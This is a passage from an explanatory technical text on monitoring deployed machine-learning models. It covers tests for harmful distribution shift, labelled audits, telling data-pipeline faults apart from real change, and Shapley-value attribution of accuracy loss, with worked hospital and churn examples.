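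On the ImageNet shifts, the best version of the method was off by 0.8 points. It did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of members, such as animal species that were not in the training pictures. The estimate's average error rose from 4 points to 11 in one such collection, and from 10 to 18 in another. The tests used image classifiers from 2022 and earlier, but the weakness follows from the method's assumption, so it applies to newer models too. If errors among older patients rise to 30% but the model's confidence doesn't change, the estimate won't change either.

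In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) look for inputs whose labels the reference data don't determine. They train new classifiers of the same type as the deployed one to match the labels of the reference data while disagreeing with the deployed model on as many production cases as possible. If the reference data determine the labels of the production cases, a classifier can disagree on those cases only by getting worse on the reference data. If it can disagree without getting worse, the deployed model's answers on those cases are partly arbitrary.

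Training puts agreement on the reference data first. With m production cases, each disagreement counts as 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all m counts for less than one more correct answer on the reference data. The researchers then train a second classifier to disagree on the production cases where the first did not, and so on, up to five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of production cases on which at least one classifier disagrees with the deployed model. Some disagreement is possible even without a harmful shift, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 fresh reference samples of size m and declare a harmful shift if the production figure exceeds 95% of the reference figures.

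The test needs few cases. Ginsberg and colleagues used it on tissue slides from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and with 10 slides it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best rival method. On heart-disease records from other countries, a variant of the test detected the shift 45% of the time with 10 patients and every time with 50.

The main experiments compared unshifted data with three kinds of shifted data, all of which lowered the models' accuracy. The results show that the test detects harmful shifts, but do not show whether it flags harmless ones. The test also assumes that P(Y|X) is fixed, and it can miss a harmful shift if the type of model is too simple to produce classifiers that disagree. The disagreement rate does not measure the loss of accuracy, since the deployed model may be right about a case on which other models could have given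 a different answer.

### Drift and performance measured together

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. It follows a classifier for 14 findings through the first wave of COVID-19. An MMD test comparing samples of 500 images from different months detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, but the classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

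They then made artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to the sample. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%. The average AUC was stable through most of these changes too, partly because an average can hide a loss on one disease. When the researchers added patients from a single hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients may affect the accuracy of such labels as well.

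Other models have also performed worse under similar shifts. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers introduced sudden changes in the make of X-ray machine, the patients' age and the hospital department, and the AUC fell whenever their test detected drift.

Badea and colleagues showed how a monitor can correctly detect a change that doesn't affect a model's outputs. Their classifiers turn each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and a final linear layer turns those into 18 outputs. The outputs can depend on at most 18 independent directions in the space of those numbers, so most changes to the numbers have some component that the final layer cancels out. When the researchers made changes consisting only of that component, all 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error.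 In all six trials, a monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm and a monitor on the outputs did not.

They also applied 30 changes to the images themselves, such as blur, noise and rotation. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To find out whether the size of a shift predicts the size of the harm, they fitted the relation on some kinds of change and tested it on the rest. The average movement in the output probabilities predicted the worsening of the Brier score with less than half the error of a guess based on the average harm. The internal measures did no better than that guess. For the loss of AUC, however, the order reversed, and the movement in probabilities did worse than guessing. (Both classifiers had fallen short of the accuracy that the study had required in advance. Two further models that met a standard set for them gave the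 same result on the changes that left every output alone.)

### What "91%" means

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time. The researchers paired four types of model with 32 datasets and ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each of the 128 pairs. Each simulation trained the model on one year of data, left it unchanged for a random number of days, and divided its mean squared error at the end by its mean squared error at the start. They observed "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the pairs.

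The figure counts pairs of a dataset and a model, and these pairs are far from representative of deployed systems. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at American airports, 11 record share prices, four record waiting times at clinics and two record the weather in Basel, so airports and shares account for 104 of the 128 pairs. The pairs are not independent either, because four models share each dataset. All the models predict a number, and nobody retrained them, so the sample provides little evidence about classifiers or about systems whose owners update them every month.

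The 91% figure also doesn't measure how much worse the models became. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for degradation, and their examples include slow growth in error, sudden failure, and models whose typical error held steady while its spread widened. Squared error grows with the quantity being predicted. If a share price doubles and a model is still off by 2%, its squared error quadruples, although an investor would see no difference in accuracy.

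They conclude that ageing is separate from data drift because they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. But a model's average error, R(f), depends only on the model and the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the error of an unaltered model can rise only if that distribution changes. The remaining datasets could still have changed gradually, including through gradual concept shift.

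The individual comparisons are more useful than the headline figure. Some models that predicted patient waiting times or the weather kept almost the same error for several years, even though the patient data drifted downwards and the weather changed with the seasons. The same shift can also harm one model and not another. On one dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then failed, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

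### Tests that run continuously

Sequential tests can also track a model's error. Amoukou and colleagues describe one by Podkopaev and Ramdas for cases where labels do arrive. It computes a lower confidence bound on the average production error since deployment, which remains valid however often the analyst checks it. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference error plus the tolerance ε. The test keeps the overall probability of a false alarm within a fixed limit without assuming a particular type of shift.

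Amoukou and colleagues avoid needing labels in production by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. These predictions are usually poor, so they are used only to sort cases into two groups. The researchers use labelled reference data to choose a cut-off for predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors, then track the share of production cases above it. The limit on false alarms holds if cases above the cut-off with small actual errors are no more common in production than in the reference data.

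They tested the method on United States census data. For each state, they trained a model on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly, without the cut-off, detected 1%. The assumption about the cut-off protects only against false alarms, so the method can still miss harmful shifts. It would miss the new strain at the hospital, because the second model sees the same inputs as before and predicts the same errors.

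Both tests average over the whole period since deployment, so they are slow to detect a late change. Suppose the hospital's model has had an error rate of 8% over 10,000 patients, and the tolerance is a rise of 2 points. If the error rate then jumps to 12.5%, the average reaches the 10% limit only after another 8,000 patients, even if every label is known. Restarting the average at intervals shortens the delay.

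*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) addresses monitoring when the type of shift is unknown. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the betting approach to text and similar data, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes. Its monitor continually updates an estimate of the direction in which the data are shifting, and 30 reference cases were enough to keep false alarms under control. However, it detects only that the data have changed and does not determine whether the change is harmful.

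### Auditing a small sample

The direct way to settle the matter is to label a random sample of recent production cases and count the errors. The number of labels depends on the size of the rise that the audit has to detect. To tell an error rate of p₀ from a higher rate p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the auditor needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

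labels. For the hospital's rise from 8% to 12.5%, the top of the fraction is 0.725 and the bottom 0.045, so n is about 260. A sample of that size would contain about 21 errors on average at the old rate and about 33 at the new one.

| Error rates to tell apart | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 8% and 9% | about 4,700 |
| 8% and 12.5% | about 260 |
| 8% and 17.5% | about 65 |
| 12.5% and 17.5% | about 300 |
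| 20% and 30%, older patients only | about 110 |

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a rise in error that would alarm a hospital, but detecting a rise of one point takes thousands, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The formula assumes that the reference error is known exactly, so the audit has to be larger if that error comes from a small sample. The last two rows concern the new strain. Importance weighting predicts an error of 12.5% if only the ages have changed, so an audit that finds about 17.5% is evidence of concept shift. Labelling only older patients takes about a third as many labels, but it requires someone to suspect that group in advance.

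The sample of alerts has to represent current patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that will tolerate up to 10% false alerts and checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, matching its patient mix. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false, or 9% overall. If the population then becomes 90% women and the auditors keep the old quota, they will still find 9%, while the true figure is about 19%. (Kore and colleagues print 9.8% and 23%, which are approximately the ratios of false alerts to correct ones.) The auditors can avoid this mistake by sampling at random from the current month's alerts or by reweighting the two groups to the new mix.

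An audit is possible only where an expert can supply the label now. A radiologist can reread 260 X-rays in days, but no expert can say yet whether a loan made last week will default. When labels depend on future outcomes like this, the options are to wait for them or to rely on one of the assumptions above.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This saves money, but a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged won't set off the alarm, so some audits have to run on a schedule. Twelve monthly audits at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Using the labels in a continuous test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas limits the overall chance of a false alarm and combines evidence from small monthly samples.

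## Telling a change in the world from a fault in the data pipeline

An audit can show that the hospital's model has got worse without showing what the hospital should do about it. If the patients have changed, the model may need retraining. But if a software update has stopped white-cell counts from reaching the model, the update needs fixing, because the laboratory is still producing the right numbers.

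Keeping the two apart takes one more symbol. Let X be the *true input*, the facts about a case as they are in the world, and let X* be the *recorded input*, the values that reach the model. The recording step P(X*|X) leads from one to the other. It covers measuring, storing, joining tables, converting units and filling in missing values. If recording depends on the true input but not separately on the label, then

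P(X, Y, X*) = P(X) P(Y|X) P(X*|X).

The first two factors describe the world and the last describes the pipeline, so a pipeline fault is a change in P(X*|X). Leest and colleagues take this distinction from statistics and base their method for testing deployed models on it.

The model never sees X. Its accuracy depends on how the label relates to the recorded input,

P(Y|X*) = Σ_x P(Y|x) P(x|X*),

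where P(x|X*) is the chance that the true input x lies behind the record X*. A fault changes that chance, and so it can change P(Y|X*) while P(Y|X) stays the same. To an analyst who has only the records, a broken pipeline can look exactly like concept shift.

### One fall in activity, two causes

Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will churn (stop renewing). One input is how much each user has been listening. The pipeline computes this with a join, which matches rows in a table of users to rows in a table of listening events by a shared identifier. If the identifiers stop matching, the pipeline finds no events for some users and fills in zero.

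Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less or because a join in the data pipeline has failed. Only a real drop in listening raises churn, because people who listen less are more likely to leave.

Some made-up figures show why the difference matters. Suppose 80% of users are active and 20% inactive, and that 5% of active users and 60% of inactive users churn. A crude model predicts churn for everyone recorded as inactive. The records then shift to 50% active and 50% inactive. Either 30 out of every 100 users have really stopped listening and now behave like other inactive users, or the join is failing for three in eight users, so 30 of the 80 active users are wrongly recorded as having zero activity.

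The table includes F1, a score from 0 to 1 that Leest and colleagues use in their churn experiments. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of churners the model finds, FP is the number of non-churners it labels as churners, and FN is the number of churners it misses.

| | Before | Users less active | Join failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users recorded as inactive | 20% | 50% | 50% |
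| Users who churn | 16% | 32.5% | 16% |
| Churn among users recorded as inactive | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Model's error rate | 12% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Model's F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The recorded inputs are the same in the last two columns, so no comparison of recorded activity could tell them apart. The labels would, but they arrive weeks later. (F1 rises when users become less active, although the error rate nearly doubles, because churners are now more common and a larger share of the model's correct answers count towards the score.)

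Even a constant fault can make the relation between listening and churn appear to change when only the mix of users has changed. If the join had always failed for three users in eight, churn among users recorded as inactive would be 27% with the old mix and 45% with the new one, although the true relation is the same in both.

Importance weighting would estimate an F1 of 0.73 in both columns, because it assumes that users recorded as inactive still churn as often as before, which is false after the join fails.

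Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the shift has altered people's recorded values and left their labels alone. Like the optimal transport map described earlier, it pairs reference cases with production cases at the smallest total distance. With n reference cases x_i and m production cases x′_j, it chooses amounts γ_ij ≥ 0 that minimise

Σ γ_ij · distance(x_i, x′_j),

where the amounts for each reference case add up to 1/n and those for each production case to 1/m. Each production case then takes on the labels of its partners. In the example, 30 active reference users have to pair with production users recorded as inactive, and they bring their 5% churn rate with them. The estimated F1 is 0.41, which is right if the join failed and far too low if users really became less active.

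Leest and colleagues tried both methods on public churn data from KKBOX, a music-streaming service. They simulated the behaviour change by drawing extra users with low activity, and the failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The figures below are the average errors in estimated F1 over 30 draws.

| What changed | Assuming F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
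|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its own assumption held and worse than no method at all when it didn't. The 0.01 is close to a best case for importance weighting, because sampling extra users by their activity doesn't change the relation between activity and churn. When both changes happened together, reporting last period's F1 would have worked best, possibly because the two changes partly cancelled out, as they would in the made-up figures, where one raises F1 and the other lowers it.

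### Reproducing each change on labelled data

An analyst who knows what went wrong in the pipeline does not need to choose between the two assumptions. Leest and colleagues propose counterfactual model testing, in which the analyst corrupts labeled reference data in the same way and measures how the model performs.

The analyst first needs to find out what has changed in the recording, which takes information about the pipeline as well as the feature values. Many pipelines can log whether a join succeeded for each row, how old a stored table was when the model used it, and which version of the code computed a feature. In the example, the log would show that the join now fails for three users in eight.

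The analyst then sets activity to zero for a random three-eighths of the reference users, runs the model on the altered records and scores its predictions against the known labels. The F1 comes out at 0.41, as it should. Other faults call for other reconstructions:

- If a table has gone stale, the analyst goes back to the older snapshot that the pipeline would have used for each reference case.
- If recent events are arriving late, the analyst cuts the last minutes off each reference user's history and recomputes the totals.
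- If a lookup has changed, so that the same payment code now yields a different payment type, the analyst estimates the new mapping from production records and applies it to the old codes.

The analyst still needs importance weights to correct for changes in the population, but must compute them from values the fault hasn't affected, because otherwise the weights would count the fault's effect a second time. If a log marks the affected rows and the fault occurs at random, the unaffected rows still represent the population, and the analyst can compute the weights from them. If every activity value is stale, the analyst can use only other variables, such as age and country. Those weights would account for a shift to a younger audience but miss a fall in listening among people of the same age and country.

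The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. The analyst runs the test once with every current fault and once with a single fault removed, then takes the difference in F1. Both runs have to use the current population. With the old mix of 80 active users to 20 inactive, fixing the join would raise F1 from 0.41 to 0.67, a gain of 0.26. If half the users are now inactive, the gain is only 0.12 (from 0.61 to 0.73), because there are fewer active users for the join to misrecord.

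Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public datasets with built-in population differences, and on three that run over time (the KKBOX data, trip durations and loan defaults). They added the faults themselves so that they knew the true effects. On the KKBOX data with missing values, their estimate of current F1 was off by an average of 6.8 points out of 100 when they reproduced both the faults and the population change. The error was 9.5 points when they reproduced only the population change, 10.2 when they reproduced only the faults, 11.2 when they assumed no change in F1, and 15.7 when they used optimal transport. On the loan data with missing values, assuming no change in F1 was slightly more accurate than reproducing both the faults and the population change.

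The results for repairs were more consistent. Accounting for the current population reduced the error in the estimated gain for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

In a twelve-week simulation on the KKBOX data, with five faults developing at once, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In week 6, a join to the user profile table was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, and a change in how payments were coded mattered more. In week 9, correcting the units in which the pipeline recorded money was by far the most valuable repair, although a test on the old population would have given it a slightly negative value. In week 12, restoring a stale table would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more churners.

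The method also failed in that simulation. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not. The fall occurred even without the added faults. The churn rate nearly doubled at the same time, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. If people with the same true inputs had become more likely to leave, we would expect a method that reuses old labels to miss the fall.

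The researchers simulated all the faults, and in the main experiments they specified which ones were present. When they combined four faults and specified only some, accuracy improved with each fault specified, and specifying one was enough to beat importance weighting on every dataset. They did not test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault. No one has yet shown that a working company's logs are good enough for the purpose.

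### A hospital that had both versions of its data

Researchers could separate the causes more directly with a model deployed at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model, described in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles, Oh and colleagues, 2021), estimates patients' risk of an infection caught in hospital. Its developers had validated it on records from a research database, but in live use it drew its inputs from the hospital's working systems. Its AUC was about 0.78 on the research records from the year before and about 0.77 in the first year of live use.

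The researchers later extracted the live year's patients from the research database as well, which gave them two versions of the same patients' data. The patients and outcomes are identical in both, so any difference in performance between the versions must come from how and when the systems supplied the data. Any difference in performance between the two years within the research database reflects changes in patients and care. Otles and colleagues concluded that the data infrastructure accounted for most of the gap.

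The gap was small and the result comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence about which cause is usually responsible. But the comparison requires only that the hospital keep a copy of the inputs its model received and that there be a second, independent way to get the same facts. It doesn't require simulated faults or a model of the population.

### How teams investigate

Most companies investigate with less information than that. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups, asking 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce to describe real incidents step by step. Faults in the data were the most common kind of failure, coming up in six of the seven sessions.

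Many of these faults had gone unnoticed at their source. One team found after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another noticed that its model was handling fewer requests than usual and traced the drop to a feature that had been arriving empty from an upstream system. A third took two weeks to trace a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that took in the source data.

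Lineage, a record of the tables and transformations behind each feature, shortens this kind of search. A participant whose team had a lineage graph described seeing a fall in sample size, checking the filters along the graph and finding the cause. Participants in only two of the seven sessions reported having such graphs, which their scheduling tools generated automatically. In five sessions, participants traced faults by hand, using their memory of how the system worked.

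Validation rules catch faults by comparing the data with what people know about the world. A rule might require a customer's age to lie between 0 and 120. One team knew that about 5% of its cases should be positive, and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with the population or the model. But the jump alone wouldn't show which of the two had changed. A rule on the range of a feature would also miss the failed join at the streaming service, because zero is a possible amount of listening.

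Combining signals helps practitioners distinguish a real change from a pipeline fault. One team treats a shift as serious only when several measures move together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. It also compares subgroups, because an event such as a national holiday changes behaviour in one country. When every subgroup changed at once, the team took this as an early hint of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an upstream outage. This kind of evidence is only suggestive, since a pandemic also affects every subgroup.

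After that, the engineers who run the model ask their colleagues, whom one participant called "our monitoring tool." Separate data-engineering teams often look after the source tables, so the model's engineers have to call them to find out whether anything has changed. Business analysts explain outside events, such as a marketing campaign or a supply problem, and they are often the ones who notice the trouble.

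Teams had no systematic record of the outside events that move their data, so they had to consult the analysts again at each alert. One participant said that without such a record, a temporary event gets into the training data, the model adapts to it during automatic retraining, and performance falls once the event is over. Teams usually do have a record of changes to the pipeline itself, because software tools keep old versions of code and settings, but that record isn't linked to the alerts. A team may have recorded that a setting changed on Tuesday and that predictions shifted the same day, with nothing to connect the two entries.

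These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers did not check them against incident records. They also come from a handful of mostly large organisations. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a wider group of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had met problems in live systems. The most common type of problem (38%) was poor model output, which respondents attributed to drift, bad data and unfamiliar cases.

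The survey also asked how long it takes to find and fix a problem:

| Time to identify and resolve | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| A week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

These times cover bad data but also slow responses and overloaded servers, which are easier to notice. They may also leave out the time before anyone suspects a problem, which was sometimes months in the focus groups. The sample is also unusual in some ways. Over a third of respondents lived in Pakistan, two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and the researchers recruited them through social media, direct messages and a paid survey platform.

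In their 2026 review of academic and industry sources, Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting are mostly automatic, but people still largely inspect logs, examine subgroups and find causes by hand. The review divided a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the predictions. No source covered monitoring at all five, and only eight covered four. A tool that monitors the model's inputs and outputs but not the tables behind them can report that recorded activity has fallen, but it can't check whether a faulty join caused the drop. Few of the tools in the review had been evaluated in live production.

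Government guidance has not settled on a procedure either. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the subject in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds:

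- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it benefits people more broadly

A failed join fits two categories in this scheme, since it is a fault in operations that shows up as a loss of functionality. The report lists drift detection and logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems, along with a lack of information-sharing about data, model components and incidents. It leaves open who should monitor, how often, and how much of the work to automate. It aims to collect such gaps, and it documents repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods. Rao and colleagues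 wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, but they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

### Putting the search in order

In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the round of phone calls with a causal system map, a diagram that shows how each quantity in the system arises from others. The map includes both the pipeline and the part of the world that the pipeline records. For each quantity, the analyst checks whether it has changed more than its direct causes would explain, as in the method by Budhathoki and colleagues described earlier.

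Leest and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts churn, chooses which customers to contact, and uses a second model to rank the promotions it could offer them. If the rankings suddenly look different, the search for the cause starts with the system as a whole, moves to its parts, and only then turns to the outside world.

1. *Which team's part of the system is responsible?* A coarse map shows only what each part delivers: features, churn scores, decisions about whom to contact, and rankings. If the features and scores are stable but the decisions have changed, a new contact policy may be sending the ranking model a different kind of customer. If the activity features have changed, the search moves to the team that produces them.
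2. *Which component within that part?* A finer map of the data pipeline runs from raw logs through daily counts to rolling averages. It also includes conditions that affect each step, such as the age of a table or the rate of errors in reading the logs. If one of those conditions accounts for the shift, the analyst has found the fault. If the shift is already there in the daily counts, at the point where data enter the pipeline, it may have come from outside.
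3. *Could the world explain it?* A map of the environment links users' activity to causes such as their ages or a service outage. If one of these has changed by enough to account for the fall in activity, the company can decide whether the change is likely to last and whether to retrain.

The last step can end without an answer. If activity has fallen and none of the mapped causes has changed, the reason may be either an event nobody put on the map, such as a new product feature, or a fault the earlier steps missed. The analyst then has to go back to the people upstream.

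Several algorithms could do the calculations at each step, including one based on Shapley values. Leest and colleagues have proposed the maps but not yet tested them, even on a simulated system. The maps would need far more instrumentation than most companies have. Existing lineage tools work at the level of tables and columns and often stop where the data pipeline ends, but the proposal involves following individual cases from the raw data to the final decision. No participant in the focus groups used causal graphs of this kind in production.

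Searching in a fixed order can also miss a second cause. At the streaming service, an analyst who found the broken join could stop there and attribute the whole fall in activity to it, even though some users had stopped listening. Leest and colleagues advise following several leads in parallel when no single variable accounts for the shift. Repairing the join and measuring activity again would also show how much of the fall remains.

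## Dividing a loss of accuracy among the changes that caused it

A loss of accuracy can have two causes at once. At the made-up hospital, the age mix moved from 80/20 to 50/50, and the new strain raised the error rate on older patients from 20% to 30%. Together, these changes raised overall error from 8% to 17.5%. The hospital wants to know how much of the 9.5-point rise comes from each change.

We can try making one change at a time. Changing the mix first takes the error from 8% to 12.5%, and adding the strain takes it from there to 17.5%. The mix gets 4.5 points and the strain 5. If the strain comes first, it takes the error from 8% to

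0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%,

and the new mix then takes it to 17.5%. Now the mix gets 7.5 points and the strain only 2.

The order matters because the changes compound. The new mix alone would add 4.5 points, and the strain alone would add 2. The remaining 3 points arise only when both changes happen, because an extra 30% of patients are older and the model now errs on a further 10% of older patients (0.3 × 10% = 3%). The calculation assigns those 3 points to whichever change comes second.

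### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, averages the loss attributed to each change over every possible order of the changes. This attributes (4.5 + 7.5)/2 = 6 points to the mix and (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 to the strain, splitting the 3 joint points equally between them.

For any number of changes n, let v(C) be the rise in error when only the changes in the set C have happened. The Shapley value of a change d is

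Attr(d) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with d) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out d, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in C come before d. With two changes it is always ½, so the mix gets ½(4.5 − 0) + ½(9.5 − 2) = 6.

Shapley values add up to the total. A change that makes no difference in any combination gets zero, and one that lowers the error gets a negative value. The work grows quickly, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, so analysts with many changes approximate the values. (Most people meet Shapley values as a way to divide a single prediction among the features of one input, which is a separate use.)

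The gain from undoing a change is not the same as the change's Shapley value. If the strain died out, the error would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, a gain of 5 points. If the old age mix returned instead, the error would fall to 10%, a gain of 7.5 points. A manager choosing between remedies needs these gains. They add up to more than the whole rise in error because each includes the 3 joint points, which either remedy would remove.

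### Causal mechanisms as the players

The hospital example has only two moving parts. With thirty columns of data, the analyst first has to decide what counts as one change. Zhang and colleagues settle this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the graph. At the hospital, age might affect a blood marker, and both might affect whether a patient has the disease.
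2. Split the joint distribution into its causal mechanisms, here P(age), P(marker | age) and P(disease | age, marker). In the language of game theory, these are the players who share the total.
3. For every coalition, meaning every set of players, combine the production versions of its members with the reference versions of all the other mechanisms.
4. Estimate the model's error under each combination.
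5. Put the results into the Shapley formula.

Nobody has data from most of these combinations. The hospital never had the new strain together with the old age mix, for example. Zhang and colleagues fill the gap by importance weighting. A labelled reference case gets the weight

w_C = Π P_prod(variable | its causes) / P_ref(variable | its causes),

with one factor for each mechanism in the coalition.

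Suppose age group and whether the model erred are the only two variables. The 4 older reference patients on whom the model erred each keep their earlier weight of 2.5 for the new mix, which is multiplied by 30%/20% = 1.5 for the strain to give 3.75. The 4 younger ones each keep 0.625 for the mix, which is multiplied by 1 for the strain. The estimated error is (4 × 3.75 + 4 × 0.625)/100 = 17.5% with both changes and (4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1)/100 = 10% with the strain alone. Both estimates match the figures above.

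With real data, each factor comes from two domain classifiers that predict whether a case came from production. The first uses the variable and its causes, and the second uses only the causes. The factor is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's.

The method needs labelled cases from both periods and a loss that is an average over cases. It assumes that the graph is right, that the data include every variable in it, and that the mechanisms can change independently. Because it uses importance weighting, the reference data must also overlap with the production data.

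The method divides up the change in the model's error, so a large shift in the data can get a small share. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a linear model with one input. If the model's coefficient matches the true relation in both periods, the change in the input gets a share of zero, however far the input has moved. The earlier method by Budhathoki and colleagues, which measures changes in the data alone, would give that change a larger score the further the input moved.

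Their intensive-care study used a model trained on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest to predict which patients will die. They applied it to only 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Beforehand, they had removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that the method should attribute part of the loss of accuracy to age. The Brier score rose by 0.0366 (higher is worse), and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the shift in age.

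They then simulated a remedy by adding data on older Midwestern patients and training a new model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the drop between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the merged data from both regions worked less well, as did training on the 250 Southern patients alone. The 36.6% reduction is larger than age's 29.5% share of the drop, but the two figures needn't match, because the share applies to the old model and the remedy produced a new one. The researchers deliberately introduced part of the age shift, so the study is better evidence that the method can find a known cause than that age usually causes the drop when a model moves between regions.

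A variable in the graph can also be a whole image. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, Zhang and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on each hospital's slides and tested it on slides from the other four. They drew the arrow from image to label, because pathologists label a slide by looking at it. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in P(X), the way the slides look, and little to a change in P(Y|X). This agrees with earlier findings that methods for adapting a model to unlabelled images help on the same data.

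### When the arrow points the other way

Zhang and colleagues give a short example of why the graph matters. A model predicts Y as φX for some fixed number φ, and its loss is the squared error. In one world, Y causes X: Y has mean μ and variance 1, and X equals Y plus random noise of variance 1. In another world, X causes Y: X has mean μ and variance 1, and Y equals X plus noise. In each world the mean of the cause then moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and nothing else changes. The loss changes by the same amount in both:

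(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²).

When φ = 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by 1. The change in P(Y) causes the whole rise in the first world, and the change in P(X) causes all of it in the second.

The example proves that the change in loss alone does not determine the attribution. It leaves open whether the full data could, because the two worlds produce different data. X varies more than Y in the first world and less in the second, and the loss goes from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first world and from 1.25 to 2.25 in the second. For the stronger claim that observational data alone cannot in general reveal the direction of causation, Zhang and colleagues rely on a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf.

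The flu example illustrates the stronger claim. When flu rises from 1% to 10% of patients and its symptoms stay the same, the crude model's error rises from 5.05% to 5.5%. If flu causes fever, only P(flu) has changed, so it accounts for the whole 0.45-point increase. But the same data also fit a graph in which fever causes flu. On that graph both mechanisms have changed, because fever is more common and flu is more likely both with and without a fever. The Shapley values are then +4.46 points for P(fever) and −4.01 points for P(flu | fever).

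An analyst with the wrong graph would therefore report two large changes that nearly cancel, when there was only one change, with a small effect. Choosing the graph that needs fewer changes would give the right answer here, but that rule assumes that mechanisms usually change one at a time. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where only P(Y|X) had changed. Using the right graph, they attributed none of the loss to P(X), but using the reversed graph, they divided the loss between both of that graph's mechanisms.

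### Comparing only where the data overlap

Suppose the hospital starts to admit children, a group that reweighting cannot supply because the reference data contain none. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, designed their method for populations that overlap only in part. They compare the old and new error rates on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to kinds of case that are common in both periods. If p(x) is the share of reference cases with input x and q(x) the share of production cases, the shared distribution is proportional to

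p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For the hospital's two age groups, this comes to 68% younger and 32% older. The rise in error then splits into three terms:

1. Moving from the reference mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates, takes the error from 8% to 9.8%. This is covariate shift toward cases that were already familiar but harder.
2. Switching from the old error rates to the new ones, with the shared mix, takes the error from 9.8% to 12.9%. This is concept shift.
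3. Moving from the shared mix to the production mix, with the new error rates, takes the error from 12.9% to 17.5%. This is covariate shift toward cases that were rare or absent in the reference data.

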